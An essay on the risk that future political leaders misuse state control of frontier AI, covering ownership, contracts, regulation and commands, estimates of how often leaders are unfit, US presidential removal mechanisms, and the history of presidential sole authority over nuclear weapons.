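# Political leadership risk in state control of powerful AI

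## State control of AI and the problem of the next leader

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Today's systems can write software, carry out research and find security holes in other people's code. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. State control of AI is a government's power to decide how a company builds such a system or how people use it. A government can get that power through ownership of the company, contracts, regulation or direct command. Whoever leads the government then holds the power, and the next leader inherits it with the office. The handover brings a leadership risk, which is the chance that the person entitled to command the technology is unstable, untrustworthy or willing to break the law.

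It is unusual for private companies to lead the development of a technology this important. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states were far more heavily involved. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) The case for a larger state role is mostly about security. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to a group of key partners, and experts think the model can exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). A government wants such a system for its own agencies and wants to keep it from hostile ones. *Who is Jay Clayton?*, a Financial Express profile of the intelligence chief whom President Trump put in charge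 of coordinating AI policy in October 2026, also cites military capability, critical infrastructure and competition with China. Companies may also need the state's help to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, a company may find it impossible to stop a determined foreign state from stealing them.

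*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) notes that governments dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowed that of missile technology, but failed to contain cryptography. The essay suggests that government control of AGI may be the best of a bad set of options, because fewer independent projects would mean fewer reckless releases and fewer chances of malicious use. It also warns that government control could intensify the race between states and concentrate power "in dangerous human hands". Much therefore depends on which leaders could be trusted with that power, and under what circumstances, but the essay addresses this only in a footnote, which calls the available arguments "highly incomplete".

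### Four forms of control

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over completely, while Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wants it to stay out. Most actual state control falls between these positions. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and the allocation of computing power rather than with a seizure. By that definition, he thinks it has already begun in the United States and elsewhere. India, for example, supports its AI companies with public funds and computing power, and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. These instruments take four forms, which differ a good deal in what a new leader could change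 on the first day.

State ownership of a company sometimes brings a say in running it, and the power a new leader inherits depends more on the terms of the shares than on their number. Thubron (2026) notes in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that the United States took nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but the stake was passive and came without board seats. A president who inherits that stake can press the managers privately but has no board seat from which to instruct them. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries no equity but gives it more power, including a veto over plant closures and other major decisions, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. A new president could use that veto immediately after taking office, for purposes nobody intended when the government acquired it.

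OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, and here too it matters who would hold them. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favours using AI shares to seed Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours a type of sovereign wealth fund. A later president would presumably find it harder to control shares held in citizens' own accounts. A fund's independence from the president depends on the rules governing its managers, which is why Kalash wants any stake to be held in a ring-fenced fund with limited voting rights and firewalls against political control.

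A government that buys AI under contract controls it only as far as the terms its supplier has signed. A new leader cannot rewrite those terms alone, but can tell officials to stop buying, reopen negotiations or take the work to a competitor. The leader can also use powers that no ordinary customer has. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that when the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on new terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

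Regulation sets general rules for every developer of a certain kind, and how long it lasts depends on who made it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers whose training runs used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic that goes into a model, to notify the government of their plans and disclose the results of their own tests for dangerous abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. It ended in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office. A new president can revoke such an order with a signature. A statute lasts longer because the legislature has to repeal it, but a new leader still chooses many of the people who apply it and can assign them other work. Officials can also idle a regulator without a repeal or a change of leader. Semafor reports that after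 Trump ordered a voluntary review process for new models, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that already did similar work, to stop its efforts while they implemented the order.

A command is an order to a particular company about a particular system. The clearest American example is the export control directive that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific account of the danger, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.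 The Commerce Department eased some of the limits on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

With command, a new leader could change nearly everything on the first day, in either direction, within the limits of the underlying authority. Those limits are often unclear. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the June directive raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar point about the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and direct the distribution of materials. Read literally, the Act might allow a president to monopolise the computing power that frontier training needs and so shut down every project but the government's own. It is disputed whether a president could do so without Congress or the courts. Commands can also be informal. Gold reports that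 the White House only requested that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, and that OpenAI complied while objecting to the arrangement as a long-term default.

### The central argument

The argument about leaders runs the same way for all four forms:

1. Control gives the holder of an office a power over frontier AI. The power belongs to the office, whoever's good judgement persuaded people to grant it.
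2. Offices change hands, through elections, deaths, resignations and sometimes force.
3. A control written for one leader binds the next only if someone else can enforce it.
4. So anyone who decides whether to grant the power must judge it against the whole line of leaders who will hold it.

In November 2026, a report commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom called for the state to have authority to issue emergency shutdown orders to AI developers if catastrophe were imminent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider this kind of state action the best bet for a fast response, and they may be right. But Newsom is leaving office, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. Becerra's administration would therefore be the first to hold any such power, and later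 governors, whom nobody can yet name, would inherit it.

Confidence in the current leader is a weak reason to give the state control of powerful AI, because the chance that some leader will misuse it grows with each successor. Suppose, for illustration, that one leader in twenty would seriously misuse this control, and that each leader is an independent draw. The chance of getting at least one such leader among *n* is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 5 per cent for one leader, about 19 per cent for four and about 34 per cent for eight. The true rate has to be estimated from evidence, and leaders are not independent draws. An electorate or a party that has picked one bad leader may be more likely to pick another. For the same overall rate, this makes it somewhat less likely that a bad leader ever takes office, but it makes bad spells longer when they come. The chance of ever getting one bad leader matters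 most if a single misuse could do permanent damage, while the typical conduct of leaders matters more if courts and later governments can undo most of the damage.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3. "Someone else" might be a court, a legislature, an official whom the leader cannot dismiss, or an engineer who holds one of two keys. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AI project answer to a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. The board could say no to a president, provided that he cannot simply replace its members. By contrast, Trump's Super Intelligence Force exists to assist the president. He announced it in October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI, and it reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. In *Whether governments will control AGI*,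 Dave Kasten remarks that American national security has both cautious people who have managed deterrence for decades and the sort who gave the country Iran-Contra, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. A new leader has considerable influence over which sort gets promoted.

The argument about future leaders gives a standard for comparing forms of state control, but it does not show that governments should stay out of AI. Armies, tax offices and public prosecutors also pass to whoever wins the next election, and few people conclude that the state should do without them. Without state control, power over a frontier model stays with company executives, who also fall ill, break promises and get replaced. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues take a sensible middle position. They want the government to prepare for risky AI research but to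 avoid creating any new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse. Applying that test requires knowing who will control the apparatus in ten or twenty years, or designing it so that this matters less.

### Three kinds of failure

"The wrong leader" can mean three different things, and a control that works against one may be useless or harmful against another.

A leader may be unstable, with his judgement impaired by illness, drink, exhaustion or delusion, perhaps only for a night. He may have no plan and no wish to harm anyone. Delay helps because his judgement may recover, and requiring a second person to agree helps because that person may notice that something is wrong.

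An untrustworthy leader can think clearly and still use his power to stay in office, punish opponents or reward friends, and he will break the law if he expects to get away with it. Delays constrain him much less because he can plan around them, and requiring a second signature does little if he chose the signatory. The only effective check, if there is one, is a person or body that he cannot replace and that others will obey.

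Another risk is an honest, sane and lawfully elected successor who abandons the earlier policy because he thinks his predecessor was mistaken. Trump had as much authority to end Biden's order on AI as Biden had to sign it. Such reversals are part of ordinary democracy and are not in themselves abuse. They can still wreck stewardship, which means keeping a technology safe and lawfully used over decades, whoever is in office, for example by ending a safety programme that needs twenty years of steady funding.

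People confuse the three for understandable reasons. Those who built a programme tend to see its repeal as an outrage, and a leader who really is abusing his office will usually claim a mandate for it. This confusion leads to badly designed laws. A law that prevents any successor from changing an AI policy also preserves the policy's mistakes, and it leaves power with officials whom voters cannot remove. These drawbacks are much easier to justify when the aim is to stop a tyrant than when it is to stop the other party.

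Sorting a real event into one of the three is harder than defining them. Hashim and colleagues call the present American executive "capricious", referring to its treatment of Anthropic. Lutnick described the same episode as working closely with the company to strengthen American leadership in AI. Both accounts are consistent with the government switching off a model and then allowing it back on. Choosing between them requires evidence about what officials knew, what they wanted and what the law permitted.

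### Four questions for any case

Four questions allow a comparison of cases as different as a missile launch, a wiretap and a model release. Who could give the order? Who could refuse it? What enforced the limit? Did the limit survive turnover, the replacement of one leader or governing party by another?

The second question can mislead, because a right to refuse achieves little if the person who refuses can quickly be replaced by someone who will obey. The third concerns institutional controls, which are the laws, bodies, procedures and technical locks that limit what a leader can do. Custom can also restrain a leader, but only while he cares about it. On the fourth, a limit that has only faced friendly successors has not been tested much.

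The Commerce Department was able to issue the June 2026 directive by private letter. Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly, asking for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and saying that the directive did not meet that standard. Negotiation ended the restriction. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the key was satisfying White House officials that the company could limit attempts to get round its safeguards, and that Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's promises about security and joint work on standards for future models. The practical limit on the order was therefore whether the officials who had imposed it were willing to withdraw it. The fourth question cannot be answered yet, because the president who was in office in June is still in office.

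## How often leaders are unfit, and how much one leader matters

The one-in-twenty rate of bad leaders used above was an assumption. Researchers have looked for better estimates in leaders' medical histories, their careers before office, and what changes when one leader replaces another. None of this work gives a reliable rate of unfitness, but some of it helps explain when a leader's character matters.

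### Psychiatric illness in American presidents

In 2006 Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz, psychiatrists at Duke University, published the best-known attempt to count how many US presidents had mental disorders. They reviewed biographical material on the first 37 presidents, from Washington to Nixon. They recorded a disorder when symptoms fitted the diagnostic definition, persisted, and visibly altered the man's personality, relationships or capacity for work, according to Duke Today's *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (2018). Eighteen of the 37, or 49 per cent, had a disorder at some point in their lives, and about one in four met the criteria for depression. The team thought the overall rate was in line with national rates, the BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president* reports.

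The more useful figure for leadership risk is the ten presidents (27 per cent) whose disorder appeared while they were in office. The psychiatrists thought the disorder "probably impaired job performance" in most of these cases. History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions* gives two of their examples. Franklin Pierce lost his son in a railway accident just before his inauguration and became deeply depressed. William Howard Taft coped with the stress of office by overeating until he was massively obese and had sleep apnoea, which may explain the political "drift" of his term. The Taft case shows how much the method depends on the judgement of whoever reads the biography, since a divided party can also make a presidency drift.

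Other counts give very different rates. *Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons* cites a study that rated the biographies of 46 statesmen and national leaders and found only 15.2 per cent free of psychopathology. It also cites an informal survey by the British Parliament in 2008, in which one MP in five reported personal experience of a mental health problem. The figures of 20, 49 and 85 per cent probably differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

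Many psychiatrists object to any diagnosis at a distance. One critic in WGBH's *The president is a "narcissist." He is "paranoid." He is "bipolar* (2017) said that a proper diagnosis takes an hour and a half with the patient, not a look at "three Twitter rants". The American Psychiatric Association's "Goldwater Rule" of 1973 requires psychiatrists to examine a patient before making a diagnosis and to get the patient's consent before disclosing it. The rule followed psychiatrists' public claims that the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was unfit. When Swartz asked the association's ethicist about his own paper, he was told that it should not have made diagnoses but that its conclusions were qualified well enough.

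The more serious objection to using the 27 per cent figure to estimate leadership risk comes from Swartz himself, who told Duke Today that mental illness and unfitness for duty are "two different things". Many people govern adequately while depressed, and a mentally healthy leader can still jail his opponents. Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for the fourth edition of psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual, says that using diagnoses as political weapons stigmatises the mentally ill, most of whom behave well. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often presidents are unfit, and could be too high or too low.

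The dispute continues with President Trump. In November 2026 The Daily Beast's *Cognitive Doctor Urges Vance to Pull 25th Amendment Trigger* quoted Vincent Greenwood, a clinical psychologist who had applied a 20-item checklist of psychopathic traits to public evidence about the president. Greenwood placed Trump among the 1 per cent of people with clinical psychopathy, though he has not formally diagnosed him. The presidential physician, Sean Barbabella, had reported in May that Trump scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and was fit for his duties, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Cognitive Health Questioned by Ted Lieu After Remarks* (2026). The two findings do not conflict, because a brief test of memory and attention does not measure remorse or impulsiveness. Neither settles whether Trump is fit for office, because Greenwood relied on public evidence and Barbabella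 works for Trump.

When a leader is incapacitated, the people around him have reasons to hide it, and some may take over his power. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025), in *Mental incapacity in high office*, describe how Johann Friedrich Struensee, physician to the mentally ill King Christian VII of Denmark–Norway, became de facto regent. They also note reports that President Biden's aides concealed signs of cognitive decline. They expect concealment to be worse in autocracies. In Turkmenistan, Saparmurat Niyazov's personality cult prevented any meaningful domestic pressure over his erratic behaviour. An incapacitated leader therefore poses a second risk, that someone nobody chose will give orders in his name.

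### What changes when a leader dies

It is hard to measure how much a leader matters, because events also affect who leads. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom, and coups are rarer when economic growth is high. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. It excludes assassinations, which may well have political causes. Of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 died in this way, and Jones and Olken could estimate growth before and after 57 of the deaths.

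For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders do not matter, these changes should be no larger than the changes in other years. The statistic *J* measures how much larger they are. It equals 1 if leaders have no effect, and it came out at 1.312, which means that the variance of growth changes was 31 per cent higher than normal. The size of a leader's effect, θ, then follows:

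θ = σ × √[(*J* − 1) / (*T* × (1 − ρ))]

Here σ is the ordinary variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points in these countries, *T* is the five-year window, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If ρ is zero, θ is about 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, and one equally far below average subtracts as much. Over ten years, the extra growth makes an economy about 16 per cent bigger than it would otherwise be.

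Growth was about as likely to improve as to worsen after a leader's death, and the average change was almost exactly zero. In China growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards, but this is among the most dramatic cases, and in many others growth did not visibly change. The statistical evidence is moderate. If leaders had no effect, the probability of a result this strong would be 0.057 in Jones and Olken's main test and 0.017 in a second test that makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves.

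The difference between political systems matters more for state control of AI. Among 29 autocrats, *J* rose to 1.621 and the estimated effect to 2.1 points a year. Among 22 democratic leaders, *J* was 1.000, the value expected if it made no difference who governed. Jones and Olken attribute this to institutions that limit what a democratic leader can do. A president who wants a ruinous economic policy needs votes from a legislature, cooperation from officials and perhaps the consent of a central bank. Their results within autocracies fit this explanation. Leaders had strong effects in autocracies without political parties and no detectable effect in those with them. The effects were also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature.

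These comparisons rest on very small groups. Only nine of the autocrats ruled without parties. Twenty-two deaths are too few to show that democratic leaders have no effect, and Jones and Olken found a few signs of an effect when they classified countries in two other ways. Democracies also differ from autocracies in how they choose leaders and how easily they remove bad ones, and the data cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effects of limits on a leader's power.

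If the explanation is right, it applies to particular powers as much as to whole countries. Growth depends on thousands of decisions involving many people, so a democracy has many chances to limit the effect of one leader's mistakes. But the executive issued the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models in a single letter, and no legislator voted on it. When a democratic leader holds that kind of power, the results for autocrats may better indicate how much the leader's character matters.

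It is also hard to identify good leaders, even in hindsight. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and found that few had a statistically significant effect. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because leaders can differ greatly even when the data are too noisy to rank them. But it is a problem for any plan that relies on giving power only to leaders with a good record.

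### Backgrounds and the use of force

Economic growth is only distantly related to the decisions people fear most, such as starting a war. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after leaders' deaths, though they warn that wars are rare enough for their sample to miss an effect. *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), by Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam, uses a much larger sample of more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. The leaders most likely to start militarised disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat.

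Horowitz and Stam developed the work further in *Why Leaders Fight*, their book with Cali Ellis. Their explanation, given on a Cambridge University Press blog, is that soldiers without combat experience, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II, know how to use force but have never faced death in battle. Rebels who gain power, they argue, have already taken a gamble that usually fails and have learned that such gambles can succeed.

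The sample here is larger than in the study of deaths, but who becomes leader is not random in the way that the timing of a heart attack is. A country that puts a former rebel in office has often just been through a civil war and may have hostile neighbours, so its situation may explain its wars as much as its leader does. Willingness to fight also doesn't show that a leader is unfit, since some wars are justified. The authors acknowledge that backgrounds are not perfect predictors of behaviour. Jimmy Carter, a naval officer who never saw combat, had the same profile as the Kaiser. Still, a leader's military record is public before he takes office, which makes it more useful to voters than a guess about his mental health.

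### The malevolent-leader argument

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann consider a rarer and worse kind of leader. They point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They argue that people with such traits often rise to power and do exceptional harm, and that advanced technology, including AI, could make the harm permanent. They propose ways to reduce these people's influence, including better measures of the traits.

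The claim that malevolent people are over-represented among leaders is the weakest part of the argument. Supporting it requires knowing the share of malevolent people among all leaders, including the forgettable ones, and the share in the population they came from. A list of monstrous dictators gives neither figure. If 1 per cent of leaders were malevolent, the same share as in the population, and each were a hundred times as likely as any other leader to cause a catastrophe, malevolent leaders would be responsible for about half of the catastrophes that leaders cause without being over-represented. The argument also risks circularity, because much of the evidence that a dead tyrant was a sadist consists of the atrocities that his sadism is meant to explain.

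The claim could still be true. Where rivals for office kill or imprison each other, a ruthless person has an obvious advantage, and people who crave power presumably seek it more often. Jones and Olken found hints that autocrats who had seized power affected economic growth more than those who had not, but the result was inconclusive and growth is a poor measure of malice. Elections may filter out some malevolent candidates, or they may reward charm. Davidson and his colleagues covered every president in their period, as a fair test should, but depression and anxiety are not malevolence, so their study does not help much here. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* calls it only plausible that malevolent people in power raise the risk of catastrophe, which seems about right.

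The practical conclusion does not depend on the weak claim that malevolent people are more common among leaders than elsewhere. If they are equally common, and 1 per cent of people are malevolent, a line of ten leaders has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. That chance is far too high when leaders hold a power that could do permanent damage.

### Ten leaders in a row

If each leader independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unfit, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one unfit leader among ten is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). If institutional controls stop nine unfit leaders in ten, the chance that any given leader is both unfit and unchecked falls to 0.5 per cent, and the chance of at least one such leader among the ten falls to about 5 per cent (1 − 0.995^10). Nobody knows the true rate of unfit leaders, so the table repeats the calculation for other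 rates, and also for weaker controls.

| Chance that each leader is unfit | At least one unfit leader in ten | At least one unchecked, if controls stop nine in ten | At least one unchecked, if controls stop half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 5% | 22% |
| 15% | 80% | 14% | 54% |

Controls that stop half of unfit leaders let through five times as many as controls that stop 90%. Weakening controls that much therefore does the same damage as a fivefold rise in the share of unfit leaders. Societies do not know how to make their leaders five times saner or more honest, so the condition of the controls deserves most of the attention.

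The calculation assumes that the controls are independent of the leader and so work equally well against all unfit leaders. That may be roughly true of leaders who are ill or drunk, but a dishonest leader has a motive to weaken the controls and years to do it. Suppose that half of unfit leaders are impaired and half are dishonest, and that the controls stop nine in ten of the first group but only half of the second. If 5 per cent of leaders are unfit, the chance that at least one of ten leaders is both unfit and unchecked is then about 14 per cent, nearly three times the original estimate.

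The damage can also outlast the leader who did it. If a dishonest leader is stopped but leaves behind controls that would stop only half of unfit leaders, the last column of the table applies to the next ten leaders. Fit leaders, who are far more common, can also weaken controls with good intentions, by abolishing an inspector or a reporting rule they find useless.

### Removing an unfit president

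The US Constitution offers two ways to remove a president before his term ends, and impeachment is the one for misconduct. The House of Representatives brings charges by a simple majority, and the Senate can convict after a trial by a two-thirds vote. The president keeps all his powers until the Senate convicts him. The House has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, and the Senate has convicted none, although Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 before the House could vote.

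Removing a president requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which almost always means winning votes from the president's own party. *A Third Impeachment?* (Singh, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 258 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. They could impeach Trump without Republican votes but would be 11 votes short of convicting him. *Winning Both Houses Was the Easy Part* (Asianet Newsable) reports that members of Congress have made seven impeachment proposals this term. The latest failed in a vote on whether to debate it. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, would rather pursue cabinet members, partly because moderate Democrats could lose their seats in 2028 over an impeachment that was bound to fail.

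The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers presidents who are unable to serve. Under Section 3 a president can hand over his powers temporarily, as presidents did in 1985, 2002, 2007 and 2021. Section 4 covers a president who cannot or will not do so. The vice president and a majority of the Cabinet declare him unable to serve, and the vice president takes over at once. If the president replies that he is able, they have four days to contest this. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, and the president gets his powers back unless two-thirds of each house vote against him in that time. The Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises Congress, calls the vice president the "indispensable actor" because the process cannot start without the vice president.

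Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment would probably work well for a president in a coma, but it is harder to use than impeachment against one who fights back. If everyone takes part, it needs 290 votes in the House, compared with 218 for impeachment, and both processes need 67 in the Senate. It also depends on the president's chosen running mate and on secretaries he appointed and can dismiss. Nobody has ever used Section 4, and the Supreme Court has never definitively interpreted the amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1*. The amendment's supporters insisted that it was not meant for removing an unpopular or failed president, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2018). A president who is lucid but dishonest therefore falls largely outside its purpose.

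Congress can create another body to take the Cabinet's place. In April 2026 the Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin introduced a bill, with 50 co-sponsors, for a 17-member commission. Each party would choose eight members, and those 16 would elect the chair. This would remove the president's appointees from the decision, but the vice president would still have to agree, and Trump could veto the bill (Cervantes, *Democrats float 25th Amendment commission for Trump*). It would be best to set up such a commission under a president whose fitness nobody doubts, although few people would then see any need for it.

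Both remedies are also slow compared with the decisions they might have to stop. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, while Congress has 21 days to settle a contested declaration under Section 4. Neither remedy cancels an order that a president has already given, so whoever takes over has to revoke it.

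## United States nuclear weapons and the president's sole authority

The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, a power called sole authority. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after their crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them. Removing a president through impeachment or the Twenty-fifth Amendment takes days or weeks. Fourteen presidents have held sole authority since 1945, which is the longest record of what happens when an office carries command of a dangerous technology. They include Richard Nixon, who drank heavily and behaved erratically as his presidency collapsed.

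### A rule against generals

The president's sole authority began as a restraint on the military. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the written order to bomb Hiroshima. Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described President Truman's role as "one of noninterference". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) dates the shift to presidential control to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported that a third bomb would be ready within days, and Marshall wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority.

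In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the defence secretary wanted the armed forces to take custody of the atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. President Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council, a committee of his senior defence advisers, adopted a policy that left every decision about using the bombs to the president.

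In the 1950s the United States had poor communications and little early warning of a Soviet attack, so President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they came under major attack and could not reach him. Standing orders in force until 1968 required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised those orders after all his advisers urged him to. The last formal permission that Knight-Boyle identifies ended in 1992. By then, satellites and better communications allowed presidents to respond quickly without delegating their authority.

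### How an order reaches the crews

Planners built today's system mainly for a surprise attack. According to Knight-Boyle, it would work roughly like this:

1. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch. Officers at the Pentagon and two other headquarters judge whether the attack is real and, if they think so, bring the president into a secure conference.
2. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on his options. A military aide carries a "black book" of prepared plans near him at all times, in a briefcase called the football.
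3. The president picks a plan, or asks for a new one if there is time. He identifies himself with a code on a plastic card, the "biscuit".
4. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the message and codes that unlock the weapons. This takes about a minute.
5. Launch crews take a card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, they unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time.

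Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. The votes of two crews are enough to launch them, even if the other six officers refuse. Launching from a submarine takes four officers and about 15 minutes.

The president's card, often called "the nuclear codes", only establishes that the speaker is the president. No step tests whether he is sober, has understood the warning or has a good reason for the order. The crews' codes establish that the order came through the proper channel, but the crews do not know why it was given or whether an attack is under way. The defence secretary does not have to confirm the order, although many people believe he does. His only role is to give advice if the president asks for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

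The process is designed to be fast because a missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Detecting the attack, briefing the president and transmitting his order would use up some of that time, so he might have less than ten minutes to decide. Cold War planners thought they could deter a Soviet attack only if the president could retaliate before it destroyed his missiles or his means of command. But the Congressional Research Service points out that he could have waited, since bombers could take off early and many submarines would have survived.

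The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. A president could order their use through the same procedure and command centre even if no missile were on its way.

### Coded locks

The first atomic bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe, many of which sat on allied bases with few American guards. A permissive action link is a coded switch inside the weapon. The arming circuit stays open until someone enters the right code, so a thief, a mutinous ally or a rogue commander without the code cannot cause a nuclear explosion. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

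Submarine missiles were the last to get coded control devices, because the government might be destroyed while a crew was at sea, leaving no one to send the codes. Until the Pentagon finished fitting the devices in 1997, submarine crews were physically able to launch without receiving codes from outside.

These locks stop everyone except the president, whose order releases the codes. That is a political choice, because engineers could build a lock that also needed a second official's code and Congress has never required one.

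### Who could refuse

Officers must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order is punishable by five years in prison, or by death in wartime. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an unprompted call from the president would lead officers to ask questions and bring in senior advisers. He said they would answer "we need more information" rather than no. He found it implausible that they would simply carry out an illegal order.

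*Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) is much less reassuring. Blair asked whether a president's attempt to launch without good cause might succeed and answered "Definitely", especially if the target was a recognised adversary and the president chose an existing plan. The command centre sends the order directly to the crews, so the head of Strategic Command would have little chance to intervene unless somebody consulted him first.

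Blair's condition about existing plans matters because lawyers review those plans while officers write them, which gives the officer on duty less reason to call one illegal. The officer would have to argue that the strike is unlawful in the present circumstances, which is hard in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it demonstrably saved 170 million Americans. Weaver was not much worried about a president who goes mad in peacetime, but he thought there was little protection against one who is erratic in a war. The duty to disobey also covers only illegal orders, so it does not allow an officer to refuse a lawful order because its consequences would be terrible.

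### Nixon's alert and Hering's question

Nixon thought it useful for enemies to believe he might be crazy enough to use nuclear weapons, an idea known as the madman theory. In October 1969 he acted on this idea by secretly ordering a worldwide nuclear alert, hoping that Soviet leaders would fear an escalation in Vietnam and press North Vietnam to make concessions. The air force put more bombers on alert and later in the month flew B-52s armed with thermonuclear weapons. The commanders' orders described a test of readiness and did not mention Vietnam. The alert produced no visible concession.

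No control applied to Nixon's 1969 nuclear alert, because raising readiness requires no launch codes and breaks no law. Nixon had thought the plan through and was not drunk or confused. His commanders carried out the alert without knowing it was a bluff.

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, an air force officer training to launch missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The system gave him no way to know. The air force removed him from the course, holding that a launch officer did not need to know this. Hering thought he did, since he would be the one turning the key. In 1975 the air force discharged him after more than 20 years of service, although he had not refused any order.

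### Schlesinger in August 1974

As Nixon's resignation approached, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told the military to check with him before carrying out a nuclear order from the White House. In some accounts, the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, could also give approval. Blair describes both men as part of a "cabal" with the White House chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Whether any of this happened is disputed.

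The Department of Defense's official history, *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, accepts the core of the story, that Schlesinger had a plan to vet and potentially cancel any orders from Nixon and later told reporters about it. Gerald Ford, the new president, was furious at what he saw as an attack on presidential authority. The historian Stanley Kutler rejects the story in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He found no document and no other official to support it, and concluded that it came from Schlesinger himself.

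The existing documents are unremarkable. On 8 August, the day before Nixon resigned, George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent commanders a message advising more vigilance. Two messages went out under Schlesinger's name the next day, one passing on Ford's thanks to the armed forces and the other pledging the department's loyalty to Ford. Kutler found nothing in either about preventing a coup, and some of the officers he interviewed in the 1980s still resented the suggestion that they needed reminding of their duty.

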